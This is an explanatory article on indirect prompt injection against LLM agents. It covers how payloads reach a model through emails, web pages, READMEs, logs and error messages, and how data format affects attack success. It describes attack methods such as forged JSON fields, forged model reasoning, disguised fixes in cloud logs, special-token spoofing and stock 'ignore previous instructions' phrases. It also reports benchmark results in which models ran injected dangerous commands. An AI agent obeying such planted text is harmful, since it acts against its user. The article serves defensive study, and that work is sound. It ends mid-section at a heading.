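# How data format and task structure affect prompt injection against LLM agents

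## How an agent reads outside data, and how instructions get into it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software agents that run on large language models (LLMs). Without addressing the agent directly, the attacker plants text in something it will later read, such as an email or a web page, and that text leads the agent to do something its user did not intend. LLM agents are vulnerable because they call tools, read what the tools return, and use it to choose their next step. How often the attack works depends on the wording of the planted text (the payload), the data format that carries it, the place the agent reads it from, and the task the user has set.

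An office assistant agent, for example, might work from three sources. Its mail tool returns the inbox as JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. Its browser fetches a supplier's web page. Its file tool opens the README, the plain-text introduction at the top of a project's folder. The user asks the assistant to find out when the supplier will deliver replacement pumps and enter the date in the project schedule.

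### The agent loop

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle an agent runs through. The cycle depends on the agent context, which is everything the model receives at one step.

1. The context starts with only the system prompt: the developer's guidelines and a description of each tool.
2. The harness, meaning the ordinary software around the model, appends the user's request and sends the whole context to the model.
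3. The model returns a decision, here a call to the mail tool with the supplier's name as the search term.
4. The harness runs the call, and the mail service returns the matching emails.
5. The harness appends this tool result to the context and sends everything to the model again, which produces the next call or a final answer.

In the second round, the assistant reads an email that refers to the supplier's order page, so it calls the browser next. The README gives the location of the schedule, so the assistant opens that file and writes the date into it. Text from outside the conversation has now determined where the assistant looked and what it wrote, as the user wanted. The assistant could not have done the job without letting outside text influence its actions.

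Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) survey 78 papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They add two optional stages to the loop: a lookup in a knowledge base and a round of written reasoning before each call. They class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and knowledge bases and training data as partly trusted. At run time, though, the prompts, retrieved passages and tool results all go into the same context, with only textual separators between them.

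### One sequence of tokens

A model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a set of formatting rules, the chat template, turns messages into this sequence. The template puts a special token at the start and end of each message, and the first ordinary token after the start token names the role: system, user, assistant or tool. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tool role as outside content that the model should take into account but never obey.

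Only the template is supposed to produce special tokens. If an email contains the same characters as a marker, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) should split them into ordinary tokens, but whether it does depends on the server's configuration. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twelve-character opening marker of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, can reach the model as either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both decode to the same text, so a text log cannot show which version the model received. vLLM, a common program for serving models, passes the reserved token even when the characters are inside a tool result.

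Below the level of roles there is more structure, and it has less protection. An email in the assistant's inbox might look like this:

```json
{"email_id": 412,
 "sender": "Orders desk, Hartmann Pumps",
 "subject": "Delivery date",
 "body": "The pumps ship in May. See our order page for the day."}
```

Choi and colleagues distinguish three levels of delimiters, the characters that mark where one piece of data ends and the next begins. At the top level, tags separate one tool call and its result from the next. Below that, curly braces separate one email from another, and within each email, colons and quotation marks separate field names from their values. Braces and quotation marks are ordinary text, so anyone who can send an email can type them.

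This causes no trouble for a JSON parser, because it applies exact rules that always give the same result for the same characters. When a sender types a quotation mark in the body of an email, a correctly written mail tool puts a backslash in front of it. The parser treats the mark as part of the body, so nothing the sender types can close the field early. Databases have a similar safeguard, the parameterised query, which passes the command and the outside input separately so that the database engine cannot run the input as a command.

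In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C writes that LLMs have no equivalent of the separation between instructions and data that databases use to prevent SQL injection. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and it processes instructions and data the same way. He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Choi and colleagues report that models sometimes read a quotation mark as the end of a data field even when a backslash before it marks it as part of the data.

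If the tokenizer keeps the special tokens reserved, the sequence contains enough information to determine who wrote each part. Edelman and colleagues give the rule, which is to go back to the most recent special token and read the role name that follows it. A two-layer network could do this, but training doesn't force a model to learn the rule. In ordinary conversations, the style of a message usually matches its role, so a model that relies on style will make few mistakes until it receives an email that sounds like its user.

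Ye and colleagues looked for this reliance on style inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. When the model's own reasoning was correctly tagged, the classifier gave it an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the same text inside user tags. These figures come from one conversation in one model, but the researchers got a similar result in several models when they put user-style text inside tool tags. They conclude that style overrides the tags. Edelman and colleagues,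 however, found that some models rely more on style and others more on misleading structural cues. Every model they tested was vulnerable to a payload that combined the two.

### Two ways to mislead the model

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for prompts that an attacker plants in data an application is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own applications. Text on a web page that a human visitor could not see was enough to steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser. The places they list where an attacker can plant prompts include public web pages, emails and code repositories, which cover all three of the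 office assistant's sources.

Their definition refers to prompts, and most later research has studied planted instructions. Choi and colleagues divide the attack into two kinds. In an instruction injection, the model mistakes outside data for an instruction and carries out the attacker's task. In a data injection, the model mistakes data the attacker wrote for trusted data, such as a sender's name, and continues the user's task using false information.

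Suppose a stranger emails the office assistant. If the email asks for a copy of the latest contract and the assistant sends one, that is an instruction injection. If the email contains text formatted like a separate email from the supplier, with a false delivery date, and the assistant enters that date in the schedule, it has done its assigned job using data the stranger supplied. Choi and colleagues express this difference as follows, with the notation slightly simplified here. *I* stands for the instructions, *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text, and ≈ means the model's output is nearly the same.

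```
Instruction injection:  LLM(I, (T, U + A))  ≈  LLM(I + A, (T, U))
Data injection:         LLM(I, (T, U + A))  ≈  LLM(I, (T + A, U))
```

The left-hand sides are identical because both attacks put the text in the untrusted part, the body of the email. The right-hand sides give the position from which the text takes effect. A defence that only keeps *A* out of *I* does not stop the attack in the second line.

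### Counting successes

Researchers measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Conditional ASR is the same rate among only the runs in which the agent read the payload. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack.

Suppose a tester plants a payload in the project README and runs the office assistant 100 times. The assistant opens the README in 40 of the runs, and in 10 of those it does what the attacker wanted. The ASR is 10/100, or 10%, and the conditional ASR is 10/40, or 25%. If the assistant completes the user's task in 80 of 100 runs with a clean README and in 70 of the 100 runs with the payload, its utility is 80% without the attack and 70% under it.

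Conditioning ASR on the agent having read the payload matters most when comparing places to put one, as *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper counts a payload as read if it appears word for word in the content the agent retrieved. In its coding tests, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro opened README and to-do files in under 5% of runs, compared with 77–88% for code and data files. A low plain ASR for the README would therefore mostly reflect how seldom that agent opens it. The conditional ASR corrects for this, but for rarely opened files it rests on very few runs and is unstable, as the researchers warn. Plain ASR remains the relevant number for judging an agent as it stands, because an unread payload does no harm. The conditional ASR shows what to expect when a user's request sends the agent to the file containing the payload.

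A low rate on either count is weak evidence that a model recognises attacks. Guo and colleagues classified the payloads that their agents read without carrying out the attacker's goal. GPT-4o ignored 81.3% of them, explicitly refused 0.7%, and tried but failed to comply with the rest. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 33.2% and ignored the other 66.8%.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Much of the later work builds on two test sets from 2024. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions call for direct harm, such as unlocking a door or moving money, and the other 32 call for stealing data. The test assumes the agent has already made its first tool call. It gives the model a prewritten tool result containing the attacker's instruction and checks whether the model's next action is the one the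 attacker asked for. Data theft also requires a second step, in which the agent sends the data out. GPT-4 simulates the result of the first step.

This means the test needs few resources to run, but it leaves a good deal out. In every case the field under attack contains only the attacker's instruction, whereas a real attacker could bury it in a plausible review or email. InjecAgent also has no task-level check of utility, as *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) points out, so it can't distinguish an agent that obeys the attacker and also finishes the user's job from one that drops the job. Its main metric, ASR-valid, excludes runs with malformed model output from the denominator.

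*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the loop described above. It has four working environments (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) in which the agent has to choose its own tools, with up to 18 calls for a single task. The environments are stateful, so an email sent or a payment made changes what later calls return. Within each environment, the researchers paired every user task with every attacker goal, which gave 629 security cases from 97 user tasks and 27 goals; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. Fixed program code judges the outcome, mainly from the state of the environment after the run. The researchers avoided using an LLM judge because a successful payload might hijack it too. Their "utility under attack" is slightly stricter than plain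 utility, since the agent must finish the user's task with no side effects from the attack.

The scores in the two papers do not describe current models. In InjecAgent, GPT-4 carried out the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases, and in 47% when a stock phrase telling it to ignore earlier instructions came first. In AgentDojo, 2024 models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack. Attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, although one baseline wording of the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases.

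Recent work still uses the AgentDojo environments. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covers 13 models from six providers on all four suites. Edelman and colleagues ran six recent models on the workspace suite with payloads posing as messages from the user. To make the ASR easier to interpret, they added a control in which the real user asked for each malicious task. Claude Opus 5 complied in 28.6% of cases when the user asked and in 29.7% when the request arrived inside a tool result. The source of the request therefore made almost no difference, although the 29.7% alone would make the model look fairly resistant. The setup favoured the attacker because it let the payload into the tool result with no characters escaped, which many real tools would not allow.

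Data format can affect these results, although neither test set studies it. By default, AgentDojo gives tool results to the model as YAML, which marks structure mostly with line breaks and indentation, so its scores may not apply to an assistant that receives its inbox as JSON. Both test sets also place the payload only where an outsider could plausibly write. In InjecAgent's example of a doctor's reviews, the payload can appear in the text of a review but not in the reviewer's name or the rating.

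## Finding the fields an outsider can write

InjecAgent and AgentDojo specify the payload positions in advance. Anyone checking a real agent first has to find them by listing the fields that reach the model and working out who can put text in each one. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang et al., 2026) automates this search. It uses an LLM to write small simulated applications, such as a hospital billing system or a restaurant booking service, then looks in each one for places to plant a payload. With a few changes, the same search can be done by hand on a real agent.

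### What counts as an attack point

Mou and colleagues define an attack point as a field together with two sets of operations. In slightly simplified notation:

```
p = (a, W, R)

a   a field that can hold free text
W   the operations that can change a
R   the operations that return a to the agent
```

A field is an attack point only if an outsider can write to it and the agent reads it. A comment box that the agent never reads is not an attack point, and neither is an order number that the system generates itself. The search for attack points has three stages.

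1. Filter the fields by type. Drop every field that cannot hold a string, then drop the strings that accept only certain values. Email bodies, comments, notes and descriptions stay in, while identifiers, timestamps and status fields with a fixed set of values go.
2. Trace the read and write paths. Go through the code of each operation and record which fields it changes and which it returns.
3. Keep the fields that have both, and write down the whole route from the attacker to the agent.

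An LLM does most of this work in the original, at a cost of about five US cents per application.

An agent may be able to read a field but never do so in a given task. The researchers therefore ran an agent on ordinary tasks and kept only the fields it read. The record containing the field also had to be editable at the time. The remaining field was a patient's medical history in one example and the note on a medical consultation in another.

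Of 51 candidate environments for the test set, 28 had a valid attack point that a task reached, as did 60 of 140 for the training set. The excluded environments may still be vulnerable, because a different user request might have led the agent to a writable field. An LLM invented all of these applications, so the proportions are weak evidence about real ones.

On a real agent, working out who can write to each field takes the most care. Mou and colleagues assume that the attacker and the agent share the same tools, so they count a field as writable if one of those tools can change it. For the office assistant, this test would wrongly include the project schedule, which the assistant's file tool can edit but a stranger has no access to that tool. It would also miss the subject line of an incoming email, which none of the assistant's tools can write but any stranger can set from their own mail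 program. It is safer to trace the text in each field back to the person who typed it, whether in an email, a web form or a proposed code change. If a colleague forwards an email from the supplier, the forwarded part is still the supplier's text.

The type filter also needs checking against the code, because it is based largely on what a field is meant to hold. A field called "status" can hold a whole paragraph if the application stores it as a string and never checks the value.

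### The fields of one email

Suppose the office assistant's mail tool returns seven fields for each email. The task is still to enter the pumps' delivery date in the schedule.

| Field | Who sets it | What it permits | Whether the task needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The company's mail service | A number | Only for opening the right email |
| Sender address | The sender | An address, with up to 64 characters before the @ sign | Yes, to check that the supplier sent it |
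| Display name | The sender | Any text | No |
| Date | The sender's mail program, though the receiving server records its own time too | A date, if the mail tool checks the format | Yes, to find the latest email |
| Subject | The sender | Any text | Helpful for searching, but not essential |
| Body | The sender | Any text, including HTML that a person would not see | Yes |
| Attachment name | The sender | Almost any text | Only if the date is in an attachment |

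Four of the seven fields can hold a payload of some length: the display name, the subject, the body and the attachment name. The sender address is borderline because its format rules out ordinary sentences but lets a sender spell out a short phrase before the @ sign. Email authentication can confirm the domain after the sign but doesn't check the name before it.

The display name is easy to overlook because it looks like something the mail system supplies. In the JSON record shown earlier, the "sender" field contained "Orders desk, Hartmann Pumps" and no address at all. A stranger could type those words into the settings of their own mail program, and an assistant that recognised the supplier by that field would believe them. (An attacker can also forge the field from inside the body, by imitating the structure of the record.)

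The last column shows where the exposure is avoidable. The assistant doesn't need the display name for this job, so the harness could remove it before the model reads the record. The body has to stay, and it is the field with the most room for an attack. Sewani lists several ways of hiding text in HTML in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, and they work in emails too. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney used common HTML techniques to hide an instruction in an email, then gave the email to an LLM summariser. The attack worked every time, although this was a laboratory test of a single summariser with no defences.

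### Surfaces that do not look like fields

A list based on database records and tool descriptions will leave things out, especially for agents that work in a terminal. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, a benchmark for such agents, track 12 kinds of surface that an agent can read from. Five of them hold text that is there before the agent starts:

- files in the workspace
- file content that the harness puts straight into the context
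- configuration files
- repository metadata, which includes commit messages
- file metadata, such as permissions and manifests

The other seven produce text while the agent works:

- terminal output
- logs
- error messages
- network requests
- files the agent has generated itself
- output from building a Docker container (an isolated environment for running software)
- output from running one

File names are an example of the first group. When an agent lists the contents of a folder, every name goes into its context, even if it never opens the files. If the office assistant saves email attachments under their original names, a stranger can put text into that listing. Nguyen and colleagues treat file names as one of five places where an attacker can plant a payload, along with file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives.

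Many more outsiders can write package documentation, because anyone can publish a package on most public registries. A coding agent that looks up how to use a library will read whatever the library's maintainers wrote. One attack in INFUSE places an instruction in a README telling the agent to add malicious packages to the project's dependency list before doing the user's task. To the agent, this can look like an ordinary installation step.

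The surfaces in the second group are harder to list, because the text does not exist until something runs. Error messages often quote the input that caused them. If a search for a supplier fails and the error message repeats the supplier's name, that name may have been chosen by an outsider. The tracing method of Mou and colleagues would miss this case, since it counts only the fields an operation returns when it succeeds.

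Files that the agent wrote can also contain text from outsiders. Suppose the office assistant copies a delivery note from the supplier's email into the schedule. The next time the assistant opens the schedule, it reads the supplier's words from a file that no outsider can edit.

One way to catch these cases is to save the complete context from several real runs and check who could have written each passage. Some of those runs should include failed tool calls, or the error messages will be missing again.

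### Cloud logs

Outsiders can often write to logs, though most people think of them as internal. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) studied agents that read a cloud service's logs to find out why something broke and then run commands to fix it. When an application fails on a user's input, it typically logs an error message that includes the input. An attacker can therefore get text into the log without an account on the cloud platform, by submitting text that causes an error through a form.

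The benchmark has 42 test items in five categories, among them application logs, error reports and build output. Thirty-two contain an attack, and ten are harmless controls. In April 2026 Shah ran eight models on each item five times. The agents read real resources on Amazon's cloud, but the harness intercepted their commands without running them. These are the results when the system prompt told the agent it could investigate and fix problems:

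| Model | Ran the injected command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
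| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

As the last column shows, Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless items than on attacks, so its 15.6% is not evidence that the payloads made it more dangerous overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the injected command, but the payloads still seem to have affected it, because it ran other dangerous commands in about a fifth of the attack runs and in none of the 50 control runs.

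Disguising the payload made a large difference. GPT-4o resisted a payload labeled as a system override in all five runs, but in all five runs it obeyed one that presented its command as the standard fix from a numbered company procedure. A debugging agent has good reason to look for fixes in what it reads, so this kind of payload is hard to tell from useful information. When the system prompt included a sentence forbidding the agent to carry out fixes, every model except Llama ran the injected command in less than 2% of runs. Llama still ran it in 30%.

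Detectors did badly here too. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attacks and Google's Model Armor flagged none. According to Shah, they caught the same payloads once the surrounding log format was removed.

Shah put the payloads directly into the test resources, so the experiment shows what happens when an agent reads a poisoned log but not how easily an outsider can poison one. A real application might shorten the user's input, escape it, or put it in quotation marks in the middle of a longer message. The agents could also run arbitrary commands, which many production agents cannot, and Shah describes the results as an upper bound for more restricted agents.

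### Hidden text on public web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for injections that people had planted in real web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. After validating the matches, they had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,400. Around 70% of these were in parts of the server's response that a browser does not display, such as HTML comments, metadata and HTTP headers (information sent before the page itself).

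In the Common Crawl data, site operators had introduced 80.6% of the injections themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in user comments. For an agent that browses freely, the outsider is therefore usually the page's owner, who can write to every part of it. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, and these injections matter only if the agent's browser tool passes headers to the model.

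Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Many of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to have AI assistants promote a business, or requests to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the files on the user's machine, though Google considered these commands unlikely to work. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the underlying counts. Common Crawl also excludes most social media.

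In a post for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani describes ten injections on live sites. Four were in HTML comments, four in page text that the site's styling hid from visitors, one in a metadata tag and one in plain view. One comment gave an agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. The metadata tag, whose invented label looked like a standard for AI agents, directed them to a donation link. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but the post doesn't show any agent following the planted instructions.

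All three searches began with stock phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They would miss a payload written like the fake company procedure in Shah's logs, or a data injection, which may contain no instruction at all. The counts are therefore a minimum and overrepresent the crudest attempts.

What the browser tool returns determines whether a hidden payload reaches the model. A tool that returns raw HTML includes the comments and metadata. One that extracts all of a page's text usually drops the comments but may keep a paragraph hidden by the styling, and one that works from screenshots should miss both. The inventory for a web page has to start from the tool's output, since looking at the page in a browser would have revealed only one of Sewani's ten cases.

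## Free text, JSON, YAML and web markup compared

The same payload may work better in one format than in another. In two experiments, attacks succeeded more often in unstructured text than in structured data or web markup. Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of format, and there seems to be no comparison for several common formats.

### Tool results as free text, JSON or YAML

In their simulated applications, Mou and colleagues gave the agent tool results as free-form text, JSON or YAML and kept the other settings the same. The ASR was substantially higher with free-form text than with the two structured formats.

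The paper describes the experiment in one short paragraph, which doesn't explain how a record was turned into free text. Stripping the braces and quotation marks from an email record leaves the field names and their order intact. Rewriting the record as a paragraph may also change its length, the order of the facts and the position of the payload, and any of these could affect the ASR.

Structured results did not make the agents safe. The tools in these applications return named fields, and in the paper's examples the payload comes at the end of a text field, inside the quotation marks. The main results therefore probably describe attacks on structured data, and the ASR varied widely with the payload's wording. Against GPT-5, an order to ignore all previous instructions had an ASR of 1.2%, while a payload written as if by the user, which specified a tool and its arguments, reached 59.1%.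 Against DeepSeek-V3.2, the same two payloads reached 1.2% and 73.3%. An office assistant that receives its inbox as JSON is still exposed to the second kind of payload.

### Web pages in four representations

Khodayari and colleagues ran the largest comparison for web content. They took 100 differently worded injections from those they had found on real sites and gave the pages to 13 models in four representations, for a total of 5,200 runs. The task was always to summarise the page. They read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection.

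| Representation | What the model receives | Followed the injection | Run ended in an error | Followed it, among runs without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The page's text with all markup stripped | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | The markup, including scripts and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
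| Raw response | The HTML plus the server's headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, matters because HTML and raw responses are long, and many runs failed when the page did not fit into the model's context window. A model that produces no summary can't follow an injection, so these formats look safer than they are. Removing the failed runs barely narrows the gap, though failures were most common among small models, which were also the easiest to mislead. The snapshot is a better comparison because it rarely caused errors, and its rate was still less than a third of the plain-text rate.

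Most of these injections were hidden from visitors, and converting a page can drop hidden text. The researchers don't report whether each payload survived in each representation, so some runs may have contained no payload. The true gap is wider than the table shows if header injections were missing from the plain text, and narrower if hidden paragraphs were missing from the snapshots.

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the gap to HTML markup, which lets the model see that a sentence is inside a comment or styled to be invisible and gives it a reason to distrust that sentence. In plain text, the same sentence looks like any other text. Markup would not help the model spot a payload in the visible body of an email, where nothing about the markup is suspicious.

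The effect also varied with model size. Small models followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4–3.4% for the other model groups. Medium-sized open models and closed-source models had rates near zero in every format except plain text. The injections were crude, nearly all of them trying to replace the model's task, and the models only had to write a summary, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an agent with tools would follow a carefully written injection.

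### Accessibility trees, screenshots and the missing comparisons

Agents that operate a browser or a desktop often work from a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a structured text description of the screen's contents that screen readers also use. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) compared agents given only a screenshot with agents given the tree as well. Adding the tree substantially lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for nearly all of them. The paper suggests that agents recognise an injection more easily when they can read it as text.

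*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) did the reverse, adding a screenshot to the tree. On a simulated calendar site, 9 of 104 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the tree alone (8.7%) and 11 of 105 with both (10.5%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few runs the test could easily have missed even a doubling of the rate. Both papers added a second view of the screen instead of replacing one with another, so they show the effect of giving an agent more information, not whether a payload works better in an image or in a tree.

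The best-controlled comparisons of format tested detectors, the classifiers that scan tool results for injections. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), removing the field names from YAML tool results cut the false-alarm rate of a detector called PIGuard from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught stayed at about 74%. Removing the markup from harmless README files cut its false-alarm rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%. In Shah's cloud-log tests, by contrast, the log format made detectors miss attacks. Format can therefore raise or lower a detector's score, but a detector is a much simpler model than the one running the agent, and neither result shows what the agent would do.

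There seems to be no controlled comparison of attack success for Markdown, XML or CSV. There also seems to be none that tests the same payload in a screenshot alone and in HTML alone.

### Why the format might matter

Mou and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to treat injected content as an instruction in free text, which has no clear boundaries, than in JSON or YAML, whose syntax partly isolates it. Their experiment didn't test this hypothesis. It is plausible, because field names and quotation marks can identify a passage as the body of an email. The protection is limited at best, since attackers can forge these markers. Choi and colleagues did so in JSON, with success rates of 31–43%.

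Training data could produce the same result even if boundaries had no effect. A model that has seen thousands of JSON tool results may have learned to treat JSON as data, whereas free text resembles the messages it learned to answer. The technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes deliberate training on tool-output formats for an agent model from Meta. The developers wrapped tool output in many styles, including XML, Markdown code blocks and several kinds of brackets, so that the model would work with different harnesses. In their agent data, they also put a security notice and special markers around external tool results to teach the model to treat the contents as untrusted. A model that learns caution from wrappers like these might be less cautious with a tool result in an unfamiliar format.

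There is good evidence that models handle some formats better than others even without an attack. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on 100 software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 4% of the bugs per attempt when it exchanged messages with its tools in JSON, 22% in Markdown, 27% in XML and 33% in a mixture of Markdown and XML. But in *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025), models made more mistakes choosing and filling in tool calls with YAML than with JSON. Both tests changed the format of what the models wrote as well as what they read.

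These results suggest that a low ASR may reflect a model's difficulty with the format rather than resistance to injection, since the model may fail at the attacker's task for the same reason it fails at the user's. They also suggest that the safest format may differ from model to model.

Length and position could also account for some of the difference. JSON adds a closing quotation mark and brace after the payload, and often more fields, while a free-text result can end with the payload. Mou and colleagues found that payloads in later fields succeeded more often, so payloads may succeed more often in a format that leaves them nearer the end, regardless of its syntax.

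Finally, free text might make a payload sound more like someone speaking to the model. The best evidence that this matters comes from Ye and colleagues, whose role classifiers showed style overriding the tags. They placed user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags and tested four open-weight models. The classifiers still gave the user role a probability of 76–88% and the tool role at most 20%.

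To find out whether style causes attacks to succeed, the researchers changed a payload's style but kept its argument the same. They first tested forged reasoning, a passage that imitates the model's own private notes and concludes that it should comply with a harmful request. The forgery succeeded in 61% of attempts when placed in a user message. After another LLM reworded it to remove phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning, the rate fell to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since forgeries with an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often (60%) as those with a plausible one (63%).

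The forgery also worked on agents. An agent with command-line access was asked to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. The instruction alone worked in 0–2% of runs on most models and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With forged reasoning attached, it worked in 56–70%.

Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary injections. They wrote 212 wrappers for one fixed command, some of which claimed that the text came from the user, and placed them in random web pages. They measured how strongly the model's activations marked the command itself as user text. Across 1,000 attempts, attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest values and 70% in the group with the highest. Wrappers that claimed the text came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by this measure. Even among the wrappers that made this claim, higher values went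 with higher success rates.

Activations correlate with success in this last test, but they may not cause it, because wrappers that sound more like a user may also be more persuasive in other ways. The reworded forgeries are stronger evidence of a cause. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained similar classifiers on a Qwen and a Gemma model and measured how much a suspicious passage resembled a system prompt. This resemblance scored between 0.63 and 0.82 as a signal of injection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison text was harmless but built from the same templates, and the paper calls the analysis exploratory.

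None of these studies tested the same payload in both free text and JSON. Ye and colleagues varied the words and separators around the command but did not study the format of the tool result as a separate factor. A reasonable guess is that a sentence sounds less like a user to a model when it follows a field name and a quotation mark. This may not hold for every model, since Edelman and colleagues found that some rely more on structural cues than on style.

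### Changing only the format

Anyone who controls the harness can run the missing experiment on their own agent. For the office assistant, this means giving the model the supplier's email in several formats while keeping everything else as constant as possible. In the versions below, PAYLOAD stands for the injected instruction, which should be harmless and easy to check, such as "write a certain word into the schedule", and FILLER for a neutral company footer.

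Free text:

```
Email 412 is from Orders desk, Hartmann Pumps. The subject is Delivery date.
The body is The pumps ship in May. See our order page for the day. PAYLOAD
The footer is FILLER
```

JSON:

```json
{"email_id": 412,
 "sender": "Orders desk, Hartmann Pumps",
 "subject": "Delivery date",
 "body": "The pumps ship in May. See our order page for the day. PAYLOAD",
 "footer": "FILLER"}
```

YAML:

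```yaml
email_id: 412
sender: Orders desk, Hartmann Pumps
subject: Delivery date
body: The pumps ship in May. See our order page for the day. PAYLOAD
footer: FILLER
```

HTML:

```html
<article id="412">
<p class="sender">Orders desk, Hartmann Pumps</p>
<h2>Delivery date</h2>
<p>The pumps ship in May. See our order page for the day. PAYLOAD</p>
<footer>FILLER</footer>
</article>
```

All four versions contain the same facts in the same order, with the payload at the end of the body. Matching them in other respects takes a few more steps.

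1. Store the email once and let a script produce every version from it, so that no fact differs by accident.
2. Write the payload as ordinary sentences without quotation marks, line breaks, colons, angle brackets or ampersands. Some formats escape these characters or give them a special meaning, and the payload would then no longer be the same text.
3. Run each version through the model's own tokenizer and check that the payload produces the same tokens every time. A quotation mark next to the payload can merge with its last character into a single token.
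4. Count the tokens between the end of the payload and the end of the tool result, and adjust the filler until the counts match.
5. Check the tool descriptions. If the system prompt promises JSON, the other three versions will look like a malfunction.
6. Run every version without the payload as well, and record the utility.

Suppose the syntax and labels after the payload take up 5 tokens in the free text, 9 in the JSON, 3 in the YAML and 14 in the HTML. Footers of 34, 30, 36 and 25 tokens would then put the payload 39 tokens from the end in every version. If the formats differ much in length, the distance from the start is also worth matching, because Ye and colleagues found that models treat text less and less as a system prompt the further it is from the start of the context, regardless of its tags.

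The payload has its own format, which should stay the same when the format of the email changes. If a tester rewrote the payload to suit each email format, the results would combine the effects of both formats. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) suggests that a model might accept a request disguised as JSON or XML that it would reject in plain English, but lists such payloads among those it did not test.

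If the free-text version still has a higher ASR after all this, position can't be the reason. Two extra versions help separate the other explanations. One replaces the JSON syntax with invented delimiters that mark each field just as clearly but the model is unlikely to have seen in training. This version should protect the agent about as well as JSON if clear boundaries are what matters, and less well if familiarity is. The other version keeps the attacker's request but rewords the payload so it no longer addresses the assistant. If free text helps the attacker mainly by making the payload sound like a user, this change should shrink the gap between free text and JSON. With an open-weight model, the tester can also train the classifiers of Ye and colleagues and check whether the payload's tokens look more like user text in one format than another.

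## Injected text that imitates the expected structure

The experiment just described keeps the payload's format fixed, but a real attacker can change it. If the office assistant receives its inbox as JSON, the attacker can send an email whose body looks like more JSON, and the model may treat part of that body as output from the mail tool.

### Four levels of forgery

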